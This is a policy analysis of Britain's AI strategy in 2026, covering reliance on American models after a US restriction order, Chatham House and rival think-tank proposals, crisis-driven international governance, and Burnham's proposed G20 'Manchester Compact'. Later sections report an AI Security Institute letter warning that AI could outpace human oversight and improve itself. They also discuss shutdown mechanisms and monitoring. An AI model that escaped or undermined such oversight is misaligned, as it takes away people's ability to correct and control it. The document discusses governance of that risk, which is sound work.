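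Chatham House advised the UK to buy and build with allies, since dozens of countries need similar public technology and have similar worries about their suppliers. Other governments had already copied the code behind the gov.uk website. Drawing on David Eaves of University College London, Chatham House argued that common cloud standards within NATO would let members combine their purchases and avoid being tied to one company. It said the government's Sovereign AI Fund could also back open-source projects in Britain, Europe and the Commonwealth that no single ally could afford.

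### If the restrictions had lasted

If the US had kept its June order in force and extended it to GPT-5.6, Britain could have kept its essential services running with all of Chatham House's measures in place, but it would not have had the newest models.

At first it would have lost little, because Anthropic's earlier models were still available and the order did not apply to OpenAI's. The loss would have grown with every new release, especially in cyber defence, where an attacker with a newer model has an advantage.

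British-controlled compute would have been of limited help. Companies like Anthropic keep control of their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so a British data centre cannot run Fable 5 without Anthropic's permission. It could run an open-weight model, which anyone may download. One such model, the Chinese Kimi K2.7, was among those that found the same software flaws as Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests. It would have been a reasonable fallback, and nobody can withdraw a model that Britain has already downloaded. But many officials would hesitate to put a Chinese model into critical services, and future versions might not be free. British-controlled compute would matter much more if Washington also told American cloud companies to stop serving Britain, which it did not do in June.

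Common NATO cloud standards make it easier to change suppliers, but they help little if the main suppliers are American and the order covers every foreigner. Of the measures listed, only shared open-source models could eventually replace what Britain had lost, and the allies would have had to build them beforehand. The University of Oxford researchers want a consortium with Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, modelled on CERN or the aircraft maker Airbus, to develop advanced AI, but that would take years.

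The other measures would have given no immediate protection. Better grid connections and health data might have helped Britain bargain for an exemption. More AI in public services would have increased the damage, unless those services could switch to another model. AISI's standing did not protect even its own access.

### Fewer priorities and safer research

Chatham House's *Can a Burnham government make Britain a global leader* (2026), a separate comment published five days earlier, presented China as a greater concern than the US. It blamed the poor results of the old "science and tech superpower" ambition on a lack of focus. Governments had produced many strategies, but each change of minister brought new priorities, and funding programmes rarely lasted long enough to create a national strength.

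Chatham House recommended the 2023 national quantum strategy as a model for AI, engineering biology, semiconductors, communications and advanced materials. In that strategy, ministers identified where Britain had an advantage, set measurable objectives and considered economic growth together with national security. Chatham House also wanted pension funds to invest more in fast-growing technology companies, so that fewer of these companies would need foreign capital.

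The method is good, but the list is too long for a policy meant to focus effort. Including quantum technology, it has six entries, one more than the government's list in the 2023 Integrated Review Refresh. Chatham House did not say which of them Britain should give up.

It also proposed a permanent forecasting unit in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to track new technologies, find areas where Britain could lead and warn of future dependence on other countries. Such a unit might have drawn attention to the risk of American restrictions before June. But Burnham has since disbanded the department, as Coleman and Lawrence note, so the unit would need to be based elsewhere.

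The last recommendation was to treat research security, the protection of sensitive knowledge from theft or transfer to foreign states, as a central part of science policy. Under its policy of "military-civil fusion", China uses civilian research for military purposes. British universities are short of money and rely on foreign students' fees, so they have a reason not to scrutinise partners too closely. Chatham House still wanted them to collaborate abroad, with safeguards proportionate to the risk, and urged the government not to delay or shelve its planned research security strategy.

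Chatham House returned to the subject in September with *How the UK should protect its science and tech research* (2026), which argues for a "more systemic approach". A report that month found many academics critical of tighter measures, according to Times Higher Education's *Tighter research security has ‘chilling effect’ on collaboration* (2026). Their criticism is serious for Chatham House because its 2025 strategy depended on attracting researchers from abroad. MPs offered a partial answer in November, saying that a better-resourced system would let universities form profitable links with China without endangering national security, according to Times Higher Education's *UK response to research security threats ‘lacks agility and speed’* (2026).

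Also in September, the institute's magazine applied the argument about American dependence to the armed forces. In *UK’s armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, Tinline (2026) wrote that the US offers the most advanced defence technology "at the expense of sovereignty". He argued that Britain can develop its own AI and other advanced capabilities without losing the alliance.

### Three rival strategies

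The case for staying close to Washington is that the best models and most of the compute are American, and no group of middle powers will match them soon. Even the June crisis ended within three weeks. Britain also relies on the US for intelligence and defence, so a quarrel could put those at risk as well as its access to AI.

Burnham's government has largely acted on this view. Days before he took office, British diplomats assured Trump officials that he would not target American technology companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). In August, after the US threatened 100% tariffs, the government signalled that it might reconsider the digital services tax (Ventura, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*, 2026). The next month Burnham agreed a defence AI deal with Trump (Koopman, *Burnham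 and Trump strike UK-US defence AI deal*, 2026).

Chatham House accepts much of this. In its July comment it said that none of its proposals would displace the relationship with the US, and its February paper treats alignment as a legitimate choice. But it opposes relying on that relationship alone, and the June order supports its position, since Britain got no exemption despite being a close ally. Britain can also stay close to Washington while working with other partners. In June Peter Kyle, by then business secretary, suggested a technology partnership with the EU like the American one (Martuscelli, 2026, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*).

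Coleman and Lawrence want to make it hard to cut Britain off from American AI. They wrote for the think tank Centre for British Progress after Burnham set up an AI Taskforce under the scientist Lord Vallance. American developers are short of sites, power and public tolerance for data centres, so Britain could offer them good terms in return for guaranteed access to their best models. If Washington restricted supply again, the companies would lobby on Britain's behalf because they would have investments there and contracts to honour. Coleman and Lawrence also want Britain to develop the technology for verifying a future US–China agreement to slow AI down, which would make Britain useful to both countries.

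They agree with Chatham House on leverage, sovereign capacity for critical inference, and open-source models as a fallback. But they want far more American data centres in Britain, while Chatham House would spend scarce money and energy on a smaller amount of capacity that Britain controls. The June episode supports each side in part. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to resist the order but obeyed it the same day, so a contract with Britain would not have kept the models available. The company then worked with the government and got the controls lifted in less than three weeks.

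A third group would put rapid deployment first. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, by three guest contributors to the London defence institute, argues that models close to the best are good enough for most work in factories, hospitals and shipping. If so, a country gains more by using them widely than by focusing on the best model. The paper proposes a partnership between Britain and Canada that would share procurement, standards, testing and a fund for deploying AI in defence.

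This is close to Chatham House's claim that factories and grid connections will limit Britain more than access to models. Both also propose that allies buy together. The deployment argument is strong for most of the economy and weakest in cyber defence, where being slightly behind can do serious harm. Wider deployment also makes a fallback more urgent, because the more work a country does with American models, the more it loses if Washington withdraws them.

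## UK AI diplomacy from the crisis argument to the G20 presidency, 2026

Pooling technology with allies could protect Britain if Washington withdraws its models again, but it would not make American or Chinese models safer. That requires governments to agree on rules. In March, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argued in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that binding agreement was close to impossible and might come only after an AI disaster. Nine months later, Alex Krasodomski, the director of Chatham House's Digital Society Programme, wrote that Britain could use its G20 presidency to lead the world towards such rules.

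### Why agreement might need a disaster

The March paper starts with the two countries that matter most, the US and China. The US can regulate its own AI companies at any time, so it has no reason to let a treaty do it. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. Middle powers worry about losing access to the best models and are much less keen on strict rules than they were.

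International bodies are too weak to break the deadlock. They have few ways to enforce rules, and the UN seeks consensus, so it tends to produce the weakest text everyone can accept. Governments also have far less money and information than the companies they would regulate. Wilkinson and colleagues note that Britain's first commitment to its AI Safety Institute, £100 million over two years, is less than a major laboratory spends in a week. They add that governments increasingly disagree about basic facts, which makes it hard to settle how dangerous a system is or whether someone has broken a rule.

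They see a "focusing event" as the way out. This is a rare and highly visible shock that makes inaction more damaging than cooperation. It might be a financial collapse, the misuse of autonomous weapons or the loss of control over an AI system. Leaders would briefly have the authority to override the usual objections. Because attention would then move on, governments with a plan ready would shape the rules that others would have to accept.

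### What past crises produced

The strongest example for this argument is the financial crisis of 2007–08. Banks failed in all the major economies at once, which gave their governments a common interest, and central banks and finance ministries already had people who understood the problem. The G20 became the main forum for economic coordination. Governments created the Financial Stability Board to watch for risks across borders and agreed the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. Poorer countries also suffered but had little say in the remedies.

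WannaCry is a much weaker case. In May 2017, this ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and it cost the NHS £92 million. Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but Wilkinson and colleagues admit that the attack produced "minimal international governance". They credit it with clarifying that states should not attack hospitals, though they say in a footnote that UN experts had developed the relevant norms by 2015.

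COVID-19 killed more than seven million people by official counts, and perhaps 19 to 36 million in all. Governments responded separately and competed for vaccines. The Pandemic Agreement they eventually adopted does not bind them to share vaccines fairly.

Only one of the three main cases produced strong international rules. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce such rules when its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers equally, people trust the relevant experts, and suitable institutions already exist. An AI crisis could easily fail to meet most of these conditions. A cyberattack may hit only one country, for instance, and investigators may need months to establish what part AI played.

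Even a crisis that does produce rules may produce bad or narrow ones. Wilkinson and colleagues accept this in general, writing that crises "have not reliably produced good governance", but they pass quickly over two examples, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Chernobyl. Within three weeks of the attacks, the UN Security Council had obliged every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism without defining terrorism, so repressive governments could apply the word to their opponents. Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, governments agreed two nuclear conventions, but these dealt with warning other countries about an accident and helping them afterwards. Governments did not agree a convention on the safety of the power stations themselves until 1994.

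The American restrictions of June 2026 are a more recent warning against the crisis argument, which depends on the United States, as the leading AI power, moving towards cooperation. The restrictions moved it towards national control, though they are an imperfect test because they followed a scare rather than a disaster.

Including loss of control among the useful crises is also a problem. Governments can learn from a bank failure because they are still in charge afterwards. If people lost control of a very capable AI system, they might not get a chance to negotiate anything.

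The paper's best example of preparation is the amendment to the Montreal Protocol to phase down HFCs, refrigerant gases that warm the climate. American officials led the drafting years before other countries were ready to accept it, and they agreed to it in Kigali in 2016 without a crisis to force them. Preparing a draft early is therefore good advice even for people who doubt that agreement requires a disaster.

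### What governments should prepare

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft "off-the-shelf" agreements now. The agreements would be modular, so negotiators could pick the parts that fit a particular crisis, and would include "red lines" that define unacceptable risks. Diplomats would set up emergency channels like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, and officials would rehearse their decisions in exercises.

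At home, each government would give itself emergency powers that come into force under defined conditions. It could then quickly demand data from a company or temporarily restrict a system, under court supervision. Developers would build in ways to shut their systems down. AI safety institutes would get a formal role in a crisis and the funding to perform it, and their international network would host teams of experts who could respond across borders. China does not belong to that network, so these teams would be of limited use in a crisis that began there. Wilkinson and colleagues accept this and would begin with allies who already share intelligence.

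They see a particular role for middle powers, including Britain, Canada, India and Singapore, which can offer neutral places to negotiate, hold swing votes in international bodies and control parts of the supply chain. Britain's reliance on American AI makes its claim to neutrality doubtful, but its institute gives it technical expertise that most of the others lack.

### Burnham's offer to the G20

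Chatham House published general advice for the new prime minister in August, in *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy* (2026). Two months later it returned to middle powers in *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), which argued that these countries increasingly recognised the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do it.

By then Andy Burnham had already said, in September, that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to broker a global AI agreement, and had presented the country as an "honest broker", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. Koopman (2026) reported in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* that he wanted governments rather than technology companies to make the biggest decisions about AI. His plan applies to AI the broker's role that Robin Niblett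 recommended for Britain in 2021.

One clear advantage of the G20 over the network of safety institutes is that China is a member. The G20 also includes the US, the EU, India, Brazil and the African Union. But it works by consensus, so any member can delay or weaken a text. Wilkinson and colleagues listed it among the bodies that had made no substantial progress on governing AI.

### The institute's warning

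In late November a cyberattack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it, although the investigation was still under way. He also said that Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

On 29 November the directors of the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote to Burnham about a larger danger. They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026), and warned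 that there were "no known methods" for making sure that a model always does what its developers intend (Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026). Burnham had the letter published the next day and quoted from it when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs.

Part of their evidence came from the companies. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. Anthropic estimated that AI had led 26% of its AI research and development in August. They also cited their institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete alone was taking less and less time to double. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, described this finding as part of the basis for Burnham's comments.

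These figures show that AI is doing a growing share of the work of building AI, but not that it can do all of it. OpenAI's figure measures how much the company used its agents, not what they achieved, and people at Anthropic still supervised the work that AI led. The cyber results concern a different skill. The directors' phrase "highly uncertain" fits this evidence better than Burnham's statement that the world is "approaching a dangerous tipping point". But the directors' point about safety methods does not depend on when the tipping point comes. If nobody can reliably control today's models, it is reasonable to worry about controlling much more capable ones.

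### Four guardrails and a compact

Burnham proposed that the G20 agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants urgent international agreement on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
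- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Openness and independent checks are the most useful of these guardrails, because governments could require them and check whether companies comply. The promise that AI will do what people want is harder to keep, since AISI's directors have just told the prime minister that nobody knows how to ensure it. Negotiators could instead require developers to show that they can detect a failure and shut a system down. The guardrail about public confidence is too vague to enforce, though it may help win over countries that care more about the benefits of AI than about losing control of it.

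Before the G20 meets in Miami under the American presidency, AISI is to publish details of new international standards for discussion. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and asked the AI companies to cooperate with the institute. He did not say whether the compact would be legally binding.

This is close to the preparation that Wilkinson and colleagues recommended. Even if the G20 fails to agree in 2027, Britain will have a text and technical standards that governments could adopt after a later shock. But Burnham did not announce the emergency powers or the formal crisis role for AISI that they had proposed.

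His domestic measures are mostly about cybersecurity, as the UK's were after WannaCry. He ordered a review of every department's defences and promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government has committed only to reviewing whether the bill should cover its own services, even though the attack that prompted these measures was on a government department.

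Timing is another weakness. The leaders' summit is in November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act. At the rate that AISI estimated in February, AI's cyber abilities will double more than twice before then. Standards that the institute can revise quickly would help, and governments could start using them before the compact exists.

### Whether Britain needs Washington and Beijing

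In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argued that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails against the loss of control over AI, but only with the US and China on board. This is more hopeful than the March paper he co-wrote, although that paper put getting the two countries on board first among the obstacles.

The difficulty of meeting the condition depends on what being "on board" involves. A statement that humans must stay in control is achievable. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement included no inspections and required little of either leader. G20 members could sign a similar statement just as easily, but compliance could be just as hard to check.

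Real verification is harder, particularly for China. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest starting modestly, with outsiders monitoring how AI systems behave through public interfaces. This would not require anyone to hand over model weights, but it would miss models that developers use only internally, which matter most if AI begins to improve itself.

The US position has changed since March, when Wilkinson and colleagues described a government that preferred to shield its industry from any regulation. The June restrictions showed that the Trump administration will control AI when it sees a threat to national security. Britain has to persuade the administration to share that control with other countries, which may be harder than persuading it that the danger exists.

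Britain is in a weak position to press the point. Trump could ask for concessions on Britain's digital services tax or online safety rules in return for his support. China has reasons to doubt that Britain is an "honest broker", because British testers depend on the goodwill of American companies and Burnham agreed a defence AI deal with Trump in the same month that he offered to mediate.

Middle powers could move first without either by adopting AISI's standards, reporting incidents to one another and refusing to buy AI for public services from companies that do not let independent experts test it. Together they are a large market, so some companies would probably comply. These measures would be most useful against risks that arise when people use AI, such as cyberattacks and fraud. They would also give smaller countries a part in writing the rules, which many did not have after the financial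 crisis.

But buyers have little influence over what a laboratory does before it has anything to sell. Burnham mainly fears AI that builds its successors, and that would happen in the US or China, where almost all of the most capable models come from. Krasodomski's condition is right for this risk. A middle-power agreement cannot replace American and Chinese participation, though it could produce the draft that Britain takes to the G20. That would be better than starting without a draft, since all twenty governments must agree.

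### The case for a law at home

The government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The government replied that this was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, criticised ministers for seeking global leadership while struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks to address.

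The critics have good reason to question Britain's credibility. Burnham is asking other countries to accept that independent experts should check AI developers, but in Britain those experts still need the developers' permission. Labour had promised to regulate AI but then, as Wilkinson and colleagues put it in March, concentrated on attracting American investment. Foreign governments may reasonably ask why they should sign up to something Britain has not done itself.

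A serious objection to a British ban on superintelligence is that it might only move some research abroad, since most frontier AI development takes place outside Britain. Other countries also don't automatically copy a strict law. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, but Wilkinson and colleagues found that the "Brussels effect" had yet to appear in AI.

This reply is stronger against a ban than against a narrower law. Parliament could give AISI the right to test frontier models before their release in Britain and require developers to report serious incidents, which would put two of Burnham's guardrails into effect at home. The law would apply directly to Google DeepMind's work in London, and to American companies through their British business. They might respond by releasing models later in Britain or by showing AISI only what the law requires. That would be a real loss, because voluntary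 cooperation has given the institute unusually early access. But the EU already requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and the large American companies still sell their models there. Parliament could also pass such a law before November 2027 without American or Chinese agreement.
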